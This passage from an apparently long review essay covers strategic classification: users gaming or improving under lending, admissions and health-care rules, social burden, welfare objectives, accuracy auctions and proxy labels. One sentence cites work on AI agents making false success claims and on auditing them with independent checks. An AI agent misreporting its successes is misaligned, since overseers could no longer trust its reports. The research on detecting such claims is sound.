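| 0 and 7 | Yes | Opens 3 points of cards and is accepted | Refused |

Neither rule leads to a bad loan. The alternative creates new good borrowers but loses some existing ones, so the better choice depends on how many applicants of each kind there are. For one improvement feature and one gaming feature, Ahmadi and colleagues give an algorithm that finds the linear rule that maximises true positives minus false positives. The algorithm compares the standard remedy with rules under which raising a score takes the same effort through either feature.

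They also consider an institution that chooses from a fixed list of criteria, such as a school that sets several routes to a diploma. Each student takes the easiest route. Their algorithm starts with every route and removes any that some student would use without becoming qualified. It repeats this until nobody games, because removing one route can create gaming on another. For example, a student who would have done an internship may cheat on an essay if the internship is no longer available.

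The result is optimal because no list without gaming can contain a route that the algorithm has removed. If gaming a route is a student's easiest option on a long list, it's still her easiest option on any shorter list that includes the route. The school doesn't have to know in advance what students will do. It can publish a list, test students after they respond, and drop a route when someone who took it fails.

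The algorithm is efficient only under the strict condition that no unqualified user is accepted. If the institution may accept up to k unqualified users, finding the best list is NP-hard. A lender would normally tolerate one default to make a hundred good loans, but the algorithm drops a criterion that produces both. The ban on false positives is therefore partly a proxy for an objective that is too hard to compute.

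Alhanouti and Naghizadeh (2025), in *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement*, use the objective of a profit-seeking firm:

u₊ · Pr[accepted and qualified] − u₋ · Pr[accepted and unqualified]

where u₊ is the gain from accepting a qualified person and u₋ the loss from accepting an unqualified one. Refusals count for nothing, so this firm also prefers a threshold of 6 in the loan example. Users may manipulate their score, improve, or do nothing. Manipulation is cheaper, while improvement tends to raise the score further and always makes the user qualified. Both raise the score by a random amount.

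For example, suppose manipulation costs 0.1 and adds between 0 and 2 points, while improvement costs 0.3 and adds between 0 and 4, with every amount equally likely. Acceptance is worth 1. People less than 0.8 points short of the threshold manipulate, because a small boost will probably be enough. Those between 0.8 and 2.8 points short improve, and those further away do nothing.

Alhanouti and Naghizadeh find that a firm that anticipates these choices sets a stricter threshold, which leads more people to improve. Some qualified people with low scores still manipulate, but accepting them benefits the firm. In the example, if the threshold rises from 6 to 7, a person with a score of 5.5 switches from manipulation to improvement, but a person with a score of 3.5, who would have improved to reach 6, gives up. They describe better behaviour by users as an added benefit of the firm's pursuit of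 profit. The size of that benefit depends on how many people are near the threshold and how many are far below it, and the firm's objective doesn't include those who give up. They also find that a fairness constraint can weaken a disadvantaged group's incentive to improve if the firm imposes it without anticipating responses.

### Three kinds of welfare

In *Non-linear Welfare-Aware Strategic Learning*, Xie and Zhang (2024) argue that most work on strategic classification serves one party at a time, and they define a measure for each party. Let f(x) be the probability that the rule accepts someone with features x, h(x) the probability that she is qualified, and x* her features after she responds to the rule.

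- Decision-maker welfare is the accuracy of decisions on the original features, before anyone responds.
- Social welfare includes improvement, E[ h(x*) − h(x) ], and safety, E[ min{h(x*) − h(x), 0} ], which counts only the people whose qualification gets worse.
- Agent welfare is E[ min{f(x) − h(x), 0} ], which measures how far the rule underestimates people.

Agent welfare leaves out the cost of responding, because Xie and Zhang don't think effort that improves people is necessarily a burden. It also doesn't penalise overestimating anyone, so a lender can maximise it by accepting everybody.

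The logistic repayment curve above shows how much the choice of measure matters. Applicants know the threshold and can add up to 2 points, as before. Loan figures are percentages of all applicants.

| What the lender maximises | Threshold | Accuracy after responses | Loans repaid | Loans in default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent welfare | 0 | 40.2% | 40.2% | 59.8% |
| Decision-maker welfare | 6 | 82.0% | 43.3% | 16.7% |
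| Improvement | 6.65 | 86.8% | 42.6% | 10.9% |
| Good loans minus bad loans | 7.44 | 89.7% | 39.8% | 5.8% |
| Accuracy after responses | 7.68 | 89.9% | 38.5% | 4.7% |
| Accuracy if labels were fixed | 8 | 89.6% | 36.5% | 3.5% |

Every row uses the same applicants, the same costs and the same link between score and repayment.

Xie and Zhang prove that a rule can maximise all three kinds of welfare at once only under restrictive conditions, which are especially hard to meet when rules are non-linear. One reason is that people rarely understand a complex rule. In their model, users know only how the rule behaves close to their own features, and they extrapolate from that. Suppose the chance of acceptance follows a steep curve, from 0.12 at a score of 5 to 0.88 at 7, and gaining a point is worthwhile only if it raises that chance by more than 0.25. A user at 5 sees her chance rising by only 0.21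 per point, so she stays. If she knew the whole curve, she would move to 7, because the two points would raise her chance by 0.76, more than the 0.5 needed to justify them. An institution that expects her to improve will be wrong about both her features and her outcome.

Xie and Zhang therefore propose a training algorithm that balances the three kinds of welfare, along with a procedure for learning from data how users respond. The institution still has to decide how much weight to give each kind. In the table, moving from the most accurate threshold to the one with the most improvement lowers accuracy by about 3 points. Out of every hundred applicants, about four more repay a loan and six more default on one.

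## Who gains when the institution anticipates responses

In the first loan example, where a higher score does nothing for solvency, a lender that anticipates gaming raises its threshold from 6 to 8 and stops making errors. Some creditworthy applicants then have to spend money on their scores. Milli, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, define the social burden of a rule h as the average cost that a qualified user would have to pay to reach an accepted point:

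B(h) = E[ min over x′ with h(x′) = 1 of c(x, x′) | Y = 1 ]

At a threshold of 6, every creditworthy applicant already has a high enough score, so the burden is zero. At 8, the half who start between 6 and 8 need to spend 0.5 on average and the rest nothing, so the burden is 0.25 per creditworthy applicant.

The definition counts this cost even for users who would choose not to incur it. At a threshold of 9, creditworthy applicants who start between 6 and 7 would give up because they need more than two extra points, but their costs still count. Milli and colleagues prefer this to measuring users' actual utility because it doesn't assume that people respond optimally, which they doubt. They leave out unqualified users because a loan that ends in default can harm the borrower, so it isn't clear that easier acceptance would benefit her.

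### Accuracy against burden

Milli and colleagues compare an institution that anticipates responses with one that uses the best rule for people who never respond. They prove that if the first is more accurate, it also imposes a higher burden. They assume that labels are fixed, that every user has some chance of being qualified, and that costs are outcome-monotonic, meaning they rise only with the probability of a good outcome.

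1. Take any rule and find the lowest probability of a good outcome at which it accepts anyone. Users who respond all stop there, because going higher costs more. A rule that accepts everyone above that probability therefore has the same accuracy and the same burden, so it's enough to study thresholds.
2. If nobody responds, the best threshold is a probability of 0.5. A lower one lets in more people who are probably unqualified, which can't help. Any gain in accuracy must come from a higher threshold.
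3. A higher threshold never makes acceptance cheaper for anyone. If it changes the accuracy, it puts acceptance out of reach for someone, and she has some chance of being qualified. The average cost to qualified users therefore rises.

The abstract's stronger claim, that any increase in institutional utility raises the burden, isn't true for a lender whose threshold is already too high.

| Threshold | Strategic error | Social burden |
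|---|---|---|
| 6 | 20% | 0 |
| 7 | 10% | 0.06 |
| 8 | 0% | 0.25 |
| 9 | 10% | 0.56 |

Going from 9 to 8 improves both columns. (Strictly speaking, the loan example breaks the assumption about costs, since a move from 6 to 8 costs money although everyone above 6 is equally certain to repay. A repayment curve that rises slightly with each point would fix this.)

The lender can reasonably choose any threshold between 6 and 8, and a threshold of 7 removes half of the errors while imposing a quarter of the burden. Milli and colleagues argue that institutions should often choose an intermediate threshold. After a natural disaster, for instance, the people who most need aid may find it very hard to change their features, but an aid organisation that ignores gaming wastes money it can't spare.

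A lender that doesn't commit to a threshold in advance may still end up with an intermediate one. In a Nash equilibrium, the lender's threshold only has to be the best response to the scores it sees, and the applicants' scores the best response to the threshold. At a threshold of 7, the applicants who have moved up started between 5 and 7, and half of them are creditworthy, so the lender gains nothing by refusing them. Every threshold from 7 to 8 is an equilibrium, and 8 has the highest burden. Other researchers had already recommended Nash equilibria, arguing that real people respond imperfectly, and Milli and colleagues add the lower burden as a second reason.

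The theorem's weak point is its assumption about costs. Milli and colleagues motivate their model with a social network that should give little weight to a page's number of likes, because likes are easy to fake. But under outcome-monotonic costs, no feature is easier to fake than another that predicts equally well. Suppose that in a lender's old data, everyone who repaid had both a credit card and a ten-year-old bank account, and everyone who defaulted had neither. A rule based on either feature fits the data perfectly. Once people respond, the card rule accepts everyone, while the account rule still makes no errors. Neither rule burdens creditworthy applicants, who already have both features. This lender can therefore become more accurate without burdening them by choosing the feature that is harder to fake.

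### Unequal burdens

The burden can also be heavier for one group than another, even if the institution applies the same rule to both. Milli and colleagues call this difference the social gap and identify two sources of it.

Raising the threshold can burden one group more than another if its qualified members look less qualified. A company that counts grammatical errors in job applications, for example, will underestimate good candidates who aren't native speakers, because their errors don't come from carelessness. A group's burden is the average amount its qualified members pay to be accepted. Milli and colleagues prove that the gap between the two groups' burdens grows with the threshold, provided that a head start saves at least as much money when the threshold is high as when it's low. Suppose creditworthy applicants' scores are spread evenly from 6 to 10 in one group and from 6 to 8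 in another, and each added point costs 0.5. At a threshold of 6, neither group pays anything. At 8, the burdens are 0.25 and 0.5.

The other source of the gap is a difference in costs. If every change costs one group κ times as much, and the groups are otherwise identical, the gap is κ − 1 times the burden on the lower-cost group. When raising a score costs a group 1 per point instead of 0.5, its burden at a threshold of 8 is again 0.5. Applicants who start between 6 and 7 can no longer reach 8 for less than the loan is worth, so the lender refuses a quarter of the creditworthy applicants in that group. Lowering costs doesn't always help, since Milli and colleagues cite concurrent work in which subsidising disadvantaged users' costs can leave everyone worse off.

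They also examined 301,536 US credit scores. Among borrowers who repaid their loans, Black borrowers tended to have lower scores than white borrowers. With an assumed price per point, the gap between the two groups widened as the threshold rose, whatever price they tried. The data show the difference in scores but don't record what anybody spent to raise a score, so the widening gap follows from the theorem only if one accepts the assumed prices.

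### When acceptance can harm the user

Milli and colleagues consider only gaming, and they concede that a burden on qualified users may be acceptable if the rule also leads unqualified ones to improve. Góis and colleagues study that case. In their model some features cause the outcome, and a user's long-term utility is

δ·h(x′) − c(x, x′) − δ₂·h(x′)·(1 − y)

where δ is the value of acceptance and y is her outcome after she responds. The new term, δ₂, is what she loses if the institution accepts her wrongly, as when a borrower defaults on a mortgage and loses the house. Setting δ₂ to zero gives her short-term utility, which is what users in the model maximise when they choose how to respond.

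Góis and colleagues compare the most accurate rule for people who don't respond with the most accurate rule for people who do. They call incentives aligned if users' average utility is at least as high under the second rule as under the first. Levanon and Rosenfeld instead define alignment by comparing only the institution's errors.

In the short term, the institution's and users' incentives are never aligned under three assumptions, even though features cause the outcome. The assumptions are that increasing a causal feature never worsens the outcome, that the institution can choose its decision separately for every combination of features, and that some users start as far from the decision boundary as anyone would be willing to move to reach it. An institution that starts to anticipate responses will then only become stricter, both to stop gaming and because it can rely on qualified users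 to change their features enough to meet the stricter standard. Some users are no longer accepted, and others have to change their features more to be accepted.

In the long term, users as a whole gain if wrong acceptances cost them enough:

δ₂ > [ C + δ·(P_lost + P_stopped) ] / ( P_improved + P_stopped )

C is the increase in average spending on responses. P_improved is the share of users whose wrong acceptance becomes a right one, P_stopped is the share whose wrong acceptance becomes a refusal, and P_lost is the share whose right acceptance becomes a refusal.

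Góis and colleagues work this out for their earlier example, in which the rule that anticipates responses is causal and has zero error. Acceptance is worth 0.5. The rule that ignores responses also uses a spurious feature.

| | Rule that ignores responses | Rule that anticipates them |
|---|---|---|
| Users accepted | 87% | 75% |
| Users wrongly accepted | 16% | 0% |
| Average short-term utility | 0.38 | 0.31 |

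Users spend about 0.06 on average under either rule. Under the rule that ignores responses, their long-term utility is about 0.38 − 0.16δ₂. Góis and colleagues calculate that users are better off on average under the rule that anticipates responses if δ₂ is at least 0.43. This threshold is below 0.5, the value of acceptance, so the rule that anticipates responses can benefit users on average even if a wrong acceptance still leaves some of them slightly ahead.

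The average combines quite different outcomes. About 10% of users were wrongly accepted before and are now rightly accepted, while 6% were wrongly accepted before and are now refused. Another 6% would have improved enough to succeed under the laxer rule, but now find acceptance too demanding and give up. Milli and colleagues' measure, social burden, rises from about 0.007 to 0.05 when calculated over those who were qualified before they responded, even though users as a whole can gain in this example.

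Góis and colleagues also ran simulations with normally distributed causal features and an acceptance worth 0.3. When the institution cared only about accuracy, users again gained once δ₂ passed a minimum. When it valued a good loan above a correct refusal, an institution that ignored responses accepted more people who went on to default, while one that anticipated responses could get some of them to improve instead. When the preference for good loans was very strong, both institutions chose the same rule, so anticipation made no difference. A further test used applicants' real incomes and ages from a credit dataset but still simulated the outcomes, and alignment again appeared once δ₂ was large enough. Simulated outcomes can't establish how much real borrowers lose by defaulting.

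### Which assumption makes the difference

The two papers differ in whether responses can change the outcome, but their disagreement depends more on the harm from a wrong acceptance. The loan example with fixed outcomes shows this if a default costs the borrower an amount d. Raising the threshold from 6 to 8 cuts the share of applicants who get a loan from 60% to 40% and the share who default from 20% to zero, while average spending stays at 0.1.

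| Outcome | Average utility if the institution ignores responses | Average utility if it anticipates them | Loss at which users break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed (acceptance worth 1) | 0.5 − 0.2d | 0.3 | 1 |
| Responsive (acceptance worth 0.5) | 0.38 − 0.16δ₂ | 0.31 | At most 0.43 |

Whether outcomes are fixed or respond to effort, an institution's anticipation hurts users if a wrong acceptance does them no harm, and helps them if it harms them enough. The harm needed for users to gain, relative to the value of acceptance, is smaller when outcomes respond to effort. A lender facing fixed outcomes can prevent an applicant's default only by refusing her the loan, but when outcomes respond to effort, some applicants keep the loan and avoid default.

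Averages also hide who loses. If a default lowers an applicant's utility by 2, average applicant utility in the fixed-outcome example is 0.1 at a threshold of 6 and 0.3 at 8. The whole gain goes to would-be defaulters whom the lender turns away, while creditworthy applicants still spend an average of 0.25 each and get nothing in return.

Those applicants gain only because they didn't foresee the default. Someone who knew that she would default and lose 2 wouldn't spend money to get a loan worth 1. If all such applicants stayed where they were, a threshold of 6 would produce no errors and the lender would have no reason to raise it. So the argument that anticipation helps users depends on users misjudging their prospects or giving too little weight to the future. Many borrowers may well do so, but this assumes more about people than the standard model does.

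### Welfare as the goal of learning

Rosenfeld and Xu (2026), in *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning*, argue that researchers should decide openly whose gains and losses count. They propose social welfare as a goal of learning, usually in the form

welfare = E[ w(x)·u(x, y) ]

where u is a user's utility under the rule and w is the weight that a social planner, such as a government, gives her. A planner might give poorer people more weight, or look only at whoever is worst off.

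Accuracy is a special case of this formula in which u is 1 for a correct decision and 0 for a wrong one, and everyone has equal weight. Read this way, maximising accuracy assumes that someone who would default benefits as much from being correctly refused a loan as a solvent borrower does from getting one, an assumption few people would make explicitly.

Rosenfeld and Xu give the example of a school with a limited budget for helping students pass an exit exam. The school trains a model on past participants to predict who will benefit, and admits students accordingly. This maximises the number of successes, but doesn't account for how much each student gains from passing or for students who decline their places. Competition for places may also favour students who are good at looking suitable.

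They also criticise strategic classification for treating correct predictions as the scarce resource, even though the field's own examples concern loans, jobs and university places. A lender with money for only 40% of applicants would have to set its threshold at 8 even if it did not care about accuracy, because that is the only threshold that exactly 40% of them are willing to meet. Creditworthy applicants would bear the same burden of 0.25, and more applicants would meet a lower threshold than the lender could fund.

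The paper is a position paper and contains no experiments. Rosenfeld and Xu discuss several objections, including that computer scientists should improve predictions and leave policy to others. They answer that research on fair machine learning arose because that division of labour had failed. They have less of an answer to the standard criticisms of welfare economics, which include its subjective weights and the need to compare one person's utility with another's. They see other approaches, such as Amartya Sen's focus on what people are able to do, as complementary to theirs.

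### Auctions for correct predictions

Welfare is easiest to define when users want correct predictions, as patients want a correct diagnosis. Some users may still care more than others about being classified correctly, so Sadi, Saig and Rosenfeld (2026), in *Welfare-Optimal Classification with Accuracy Auctions*, let each user place a private value v on a correct prediction and look for the rule h that maximises E[ v·1{h(x) = y} ].

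Suppose three patients have identical features, so any rule must give them the same diagnosis. One is ill and values a correct diagnosis at 5. The other two are healthy and value it at 2 and 1. The most accurate rule declares all three healthy, which is right for two of them and produces a total welfare of 3. Declaring all three ill is right for only one, but produces a welfare of 5.

Sadi and colleagues show that if the system simply asked patients for their values, everyone would claim the highest value allowed, and the system would be back to maximising accuracy. They use an auction instead. Users in the training data submit bids, and the learning algorithm uses each bid as the weight on that user's error. Raising a bid can never turn a user's own correct prediction into a wrong one. Users who receive correct predictions pay the lowest bid that would still have secured one, and everyone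 else pays nothing. In the example, the ill patient pays 3. A higher bid wouldn't change that amount, and a bid below 3 would lose her a diagnosis worth 5 to her, so she does best to bid her true value.

For common linear classifiers, the expected total of all payments stays below a fixed limit no matter how large the training set is. A user pays only if the rule would misclassify her without her bid, which can happen only close to the decision boundary. As the data grow, more users fall within any given distance of the boundary, but the distance within which one bid can matter shrinks at the same rate. Nearest-neighbour classifiers, which copy the labels of similar users, have no such limit if some labels are noisy, because total payments then grow in proportion to the data.

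Sadi and colleagues tested the method on US census data by predicting people's incomes. They invented the users' values. When values depended on weekly working hours, maximising welfare instead of accuracy raised welfare by up to 5% with little loss of accuracy. When one class of users valued correct predictions much more than the other, welfare rose by up to 23% and accuracy fell by up to 21%, because the rule made more errors on the users with low values. No more than 20 users had to pay.

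Users who arrive after training pay nothing, so a few people near the boundary pay for a rule that serves everyone. Sadi and colleagues suggest that the system could cover these payments itself. Oddly, the system already has the correct labels of the people who bid and could just tell them. The method doesn't extend to lending, because an applicant who expects to default won't bid to be correctly refused.

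### Measuring welfare

The auction removes the incentive to exaggerate, but it makes willingness to pay a proxy for benefit, and what someone will pay depends on her means as well as her need. Sadi and colleagues acknowledge that some users may be unable to afford to bid their true value. If the ill patient can afford to bid only 2, the auction computes a welfare of 3 for declaring everyone healthy and 2 for declaring everyone ill, and she gets the wrong diagnosis.

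Other measures of welfare also have gaps. The direction of Milli and colleagues' result doesn't depend on the exact burden of gaining a point, but a lender that wants to balance accuracy against burden at some threshold between 6 and 8 needs to know it. Rosenfeld and Xu admit that welfare is hard to estimate, since it depends on what people would do and what would happen to them under an untried rule. Most studies combine real data with simulated behaviour. Rosenfeld and Xu also warn that a planner may specify the wrong welfare function.

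A small mistake in such a function can have large effects. In the loan example with fixed outcomes, suppose a planner wants to maximise the applicants' average utility, and a default reduces the borrower's utility by d. If d is less than about 1.17, the best policy is to lend to everyone, which gives an average of 1 − 0.6d. If d is greater, the best threshold is 8, and the average is 0.3. Suppose d is 2, but the planner measures welfare by asking applicants how satisfied they are a month after the decision, before anyone has defaulted. The planner would conclude that the lender should accept everybody, because average welfare in the survey would then be 1, but the applicants' true average would be −0.2.

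## When the recorded label is itself a proxy

A lender can mistake the label it records for the outcome it wants. It wants solvent borrowers (V), but its database records only whether they missed a payment within twelve months (Y). Most models use one symbol for both, and their theorems hold for whatever the database records as Y.

### From error against Y to error against V

Suppose an institution has published a rule h and users have responded to it. If the decision agrees with Y, and Y agrees with V, then the decision agrees with V. A decision can therefore be wrong about V only if it is wrong about Y or if Y and V disagree. The probability that at least one of these happens is no more than the sum of their probabilities:

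Pr[ h(Δ(x)) ≠ V ] ≤ Pr[ h(Δ(x)) ≠ Y ] + Pr[ Y ≠ V ]

The first term on the right is the strategic error as the institution measures it, and the second is the mismatch between label and intention. The sum can overstate the error because two mistakes can cancel. If a lender refuses someone who would have paid for a year and then defaulted, its decision is wrong by Y but right by V. Subtracting twice the probability that both mistakes occur turns the inequality into an equality. If a rule makes no errors against Y, its error against V equals the mismatch.

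These probabilities describe people after they have responded to h, so the mismatch depends on the rule. Suppose an analyst compares the labels of 1,000 past borrowers with a careful assessment of their finances and finds that they disagree in 2% of cases. Adding two percentage points to every error estimate is valid only if the mismatch stays at 2% under a new rule.

### Paying for a year with borrowed money

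In the first loan example, nobody adds more than 2 points to a score, and only applicants who start at 6 or above are solvent, however they respond. Suppose that in the old data solvent borrowers made all twelve payments and insolvent ones didn't, so Y and V matched for everybody.

The lender now sets a threshold of 6. Applicants who start between 4 and 6 raise their scores by opening credit lines elsewhere, since unused credit improves a score. Once they have the loan, they draw on those lines to pay the instalments. The credit lasts a little over a year, and they default in the fourteenth month. They don't need to know how the lender defines its label, because they are just paying for as long as they can.

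Assume that anyone whose score is at least 6 after responding can pay for twelve months. The table gives shares of all applicants.

| Threshold | Accepted | Error against Y | Apparent improvement | Y and V disagree | Error against V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 60% | 0% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 7 | 50% | 0% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 8 | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 9 | 30% | 10% | 0% | 0% | 10% |

The lender's records are identical to those in the earlier example, where a higher score did make applicants able to repay. At a threshold of 6, every borrower pays for a year, including the fifth of all applicants who borrow and would otherwise have defaulted. But a third of the loans are bad by the standard the lender intended.

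As in the earlier example, a lender that maximises good loans minus bad loans will choose a threshold of 6, where the recorded balance is 60% of applicants. The balance measured by V is only 20% at that threshold, compared with 40% at a threshold of 8. A lender that treats every response as gaming would choose 8, and would be right about solvency but wrong about its own label.

Experimenting with the rule doesn't reveal the problem. If the lender varied its threshold at random and compared the results, as in the causal methods described earlier, it would correctly conclude that raising a score to 6 makes people pay for twelve months, but this is an effect on Y, the recorded label. Retraining on new data doesn't help either, because everyone with a score of 6 now has a good label.

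One objection is that such an accurate label should be hard to fake. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) argues that proxies with few errors are hard to game because they usually have a causal link to what they stand for. The paper allows a narrow set of exceptions. For example, police might identify gang members by watching who enters and leaves a hideout, but a gang that knew this could game the proxy and make it invalid.

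The objection is partly right for loans, because paying twelve instalments is much harder than opening a credit card. But a label's accuracy in old data shows only that few people had faked it under the old rule. In the example, the new threshold gives people a reason to open credit lines, and they then use that credit to keep paying their instalments.

Maximising a proxy can work against the goal even if the two differ little on average. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) models a measure M as the goal G plus a discrepancy ξ. In this model, Goodhart's law is very weak if ξ is normally distributed. But if ξ has heavier tails, which make very large discrepancies more likely, maximising M can reduce G.

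### Health spending and re-arrest

Y and V can also differ when nobody responds to the rule. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) lists several common cases in which institutions predict the cost of care instead of medical need, re-arrest instead of recidivism, loan default instead of creditworthiness, and supervisors' reviews instead of job performance.

The best-known case is an algorithm that selects patients for extra care, which Obermeyer and colleagues studied in 2019. It predicted future health spending as a proxy for health need. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) recounts that the algorithm seemed well calibrated for Black and white patients when judged by spending. Obermeyer and colleagues then compared its scores with more direct measures of health and found large racial disparities. Black patients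 had less access to care, so less was spent on them than on white patients with similar needs.

Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%, a result also reported in *Ethical Issues of Digital Twins for Personalized Health Care Service*. They studied one algorithm at one academic medical centre, and *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* notes their caution that the findings may not apply elsewhere. Still, the study shows that checking a prediction only against its own label can miss a large error. The first term of the bound was similar for both groups, but the mismatch differed.

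The choice of spending has a practical explanation. Liu and colleagues point out that hospitals collect data largely to bill insurers, so spending is what they have on record.

Re-arrest, when used as a label for reoffending, has the same weakness. Suppose a risk tool correctly predicts that 30% of released defendants in each of two districts will be arrested again. If police arrest 90% of reoffenders in the first district and 60% in the second, the true reoffending rates are 33% and 50%. The tool understates the risk of reoffending in both districts, but by much more in the second.

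Nobody knows the true offense rates behind arrest data, but a sensitivity analysis can show how far they would have to differ from the recorded arrest rates to overturn a conclusion. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020) developed such an analysis in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*. They applied it to two criminal justice datasets and found that even a small bias in the labels could call the results of a fairness analysis into question.

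### Strategic models with imperfect labels

Statisticians have long studied labels with errors in them. The simplest case is a label that is wrong with the same probability ρ for everyone, whatever the rule. If ρ is below one half, then

error against Y = ρ + (1 − 2ρ) · error against V

so the rule that is best for Y is also best for V. *Classification with imperfect training labels* (2018) extends this to more general conditions. A rule's excess error on the true label, compared with the best possible rule, is at most a constant times its excess risk on the noisy label, and the constant is the same for every rule. The loan example violates any such bound, because thresholds of 6 and 8 have the same error against Y and different errors against V.

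A few strategic models include noisy labels, but people can't influence the noise. In *Conservative classifiers do consistently well with improving agents* (2025), people really improve, and the training labels are sometimes wrong, with a probability that may depend on a person's features. The paper notes that researchers know much less about noise when people respond to a rule than when they don't. *The Active and Noise-Tolerant Strategic Perceptron* (Balcan and Beyhaghi, 2025) allows some people's labels to disagree with the best linear rule. But every label the institution requests is the true one, so the noise reflects the limits of linear rules, not a gap between Y and V.

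Their algorithm collects labels only for people it has refused, because people who changed their features did so to be accepted. This works if an expert can review a refused application, but not if the label is repayment.

*Automating Data Annotation under Strategic Human Agents* (Xie and Zhang, 2024) contains the closest model. A college retrains its admission rule every year on three kinds of data: everything it used before, a few students labelled by people, and many of last year's applicants, whom it labels as qualified if its own rule accepted them. For this last group, the recorded label is the decision itself, so the rule's error against the label is zero by construction, and any error about their true qualification is mismatch.

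Suppose the training data contain two qualified and two unqualified students. Four applicants respond to the rule, and their responses make three of them qualified, but the rule accepts all four and labels them as qualified. The college adds these four to the training data, along with two students labelled by people, one as qualified and one as unqualified. The share of positive labels rises from 50% to 70%, so the next rule will be more lenient.

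Xie and Zhang prove that the acceptance rate rises every year, and that the college eventually accepts everyone if it has too few human labels for each label made by the rule. In their experiments on several datasets, acceptance tended towards 100% with five human labels for every hundred made by the rule. True qualification can fall after the first year, because more lenient rules give people less reason to improve. The proofs assume that:

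- every change of features is a real improvement
- users respond to the previous year's rule at a quadratic cost
- the institution can fit its training data perfectly
- higher features always make someone more likely to be qualified, and more likely to be labelled so by people

Qualification falls only under further conditions on how features are distributed and how they affect qualification. The mismatch in this model arises without any gaming.

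Xie and Zhang propose labelling applicants at random, so that an applicant with an estimated 60% chance of being qualified gets a positive label with 60% probability. This stops the drift, but the rule then converges to the human labellers' judgement, including any bias in it.

Strategyproof regression, a separate line of research, does study people who manipulate labels. In *Tight Efficiency Guarantees for Strategyproof Linear Regression*, Huang, Pan and colleagues (2026) cite the clothing chain Zara, whose store managers often inflated their shipment requests when popular items were scarce. Suppose three managers need 10, 12 and 20 units, and the company sends each of them the average request, which is 14 if all three are honest. The third manager can get her 20 by asking for 38. If the company uses the middle request instead, she gains nothing by exaggerating, but everyone receives 12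 units and the total squared error is 68, compared with 56 for the average of honest requests.

Huang and colleagues extend this idea to regressions with d coefficients. Under their rule, nobody gains by lying, and the squared error is at most d + 1 times that of the best fit to the true labels. They prove that no deterministic rule that removes the gain from lying can guarantee a smaller multiple.

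According to *Strategyproof Linear Regression in High Dimensions* (2018), most papers in that field treat features as public and labels as private information that people can misreport. Strategic classification usually does the reverse, but the borrowers in the loan example change both their features and their labels. The borrowers want acceptance, whereas the people in Huang and colleagues' model want accurate predictions. The borrowers' label is also a record of payments rather than a report. In *Strategyproof Decision-Making in Panel Data Settings and Beyond* (2022), people alter outcomes recorded before an intervention, but the institution uses those outcomes to choose the intervention, not to score its rule.

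Seven searches of preprints found no model in which the people being classified can influence the recorded label and that label differs from the intended outcome. This is only moderate evidence that none exists, because the searches didn't cover economics journals. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of pay separates what an employer values from what it can measure, so economists may well have studied something similar.

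### Telling solvency from a year of payments

Guerdan and colleagues divide building a predictor into two steps. The institution first decides how its records represent V, and then trains a model to predict that representation. It can check the second step on data held back from training, but not the first, because V isn't in the data. Guerdan and colleagues recommend a thought experiment called the Oracle Test, in which the institution imagines a model that predicts the label perfectly and considers what concerns would remain. For a lender with a threshold of 6, the obvious concern is what happens after the twelfth month.

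The lender can bound its error against V without new data. If Y and V agreed in the old data and can now disagree only for applicants who moved, the mismatch is no larger than the share who moved. At a threshold of 6, a fifth of all applicants score exactly 6, so the error is between 0% and 20%. At a threshold of 8, a fifth score exactly 8, so the range is the same, although the true error is zero. The lender can tell from the bunching how many applicants moved, but not whether they became solvent.

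Later outcomes would show the difference. If the label were no default within 24 months, it would include the defaults in the fourteenth month. A longer window also makes the label harder to fake, because borrowed money has to last longer. But the lender must then wait two years to evaluate each rule.

An audit is faster. The lender could examine all the debts and income of a random sample of its borrowers. At a threshold of 6, a third of borrowers are insolvent, so an audit of ten has a 98% chance of finding at least one. Auditing borrowers at the threshold is even better. In this idealised example, all of them are insolvent if they borrowed elsewhere and none are if they really improved, so a single audit would distinguish the two cases. The lender can also audit applicants it refused, whose repayments it will never see.

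A second measure that users had no reason to influence can help check the recorded label. For example, a borrower's total debt with all lenders rises if she pays her instalments with borrowed money, but should not rise if she has become solvent. Guerdan and colleagues suggest training a model on one proxy and testing it on others. Researchers can also compare candidate labels before choosing one. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* used a sample of 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data, to test which of total costs, avoidable costs and the number of active chronic conditions was the least distorted label.

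With three yes-or-no measures of V, latent class analysis can estimate how often each one is wrong, even though nobody observes V. The seven unknowns are the share of people with a good V and two error rates for each measure. The eight possible combinations of results provide seven independent frequencies, just enough to solve for the unknowns. But the method requires the measures' errors to be independent among people with the same V. Someone who pays her loan with borrowed money may pay her rent and phone bill with it too. All three measures would then be wrong, and their agreement would look like strong evidence that she is solvent.

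Combining several audits depends on the same assumption, that their errors are independent. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026), a paper about rewarding AI agents for reported successes, contains a theorem that limits profitable false claims to the product of the checks' miss rates. Three independent checks that each catch half of all false claims would let through at most 12.5%. If all three rely on the same bank statement, they may let through half.

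The lender also has to keep its second measure, total debt, out of the acceptance rule. If total debt counts towards acceptance, applicants will have a reason to hide it, for instance by borrowing from relatives, and the lender will need another way to check who is solvent.

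## When the evaluator's aim differs from society's

The audits in the previous section check whether a lender finds the borrowers it is looking for, but not whether it should be looking for them. In *Strategic Evaluation*, Laufer, Levy and colleagues (2023) study evaluators whose aims may differ from what society expects of them. They observe that research on strategic behaviour usually assumes two players, an evaluator and the person it evaluates, often without stating this assumption. Their model adds society as a third player.

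### Four sets of states

In this model, society wants to find people with some property but can't test for it, so it leaves the job to an evaluator, who designs a test. Each person is in a state, which is a description detailed enough to cover anything that might matter. A sprinter's state, for instance, includes her speed, her training and the conditions of the race. With a limited budget of effort, she can move from her initial state to another. The model has four sets of states:

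- I_s, the states that society values
- I_e, the states that the evaluator values
- P, the states that pass the test
- R, the states that the person can reach

She can pass only if some state is in both P and R. In the terms of the earlier sections, I_e corresponds to the intended outcome V, and P to a favourable decision. The two-party models have no counterpart to I_s.

Laufer and colleagues use the sets to separate three gaps:

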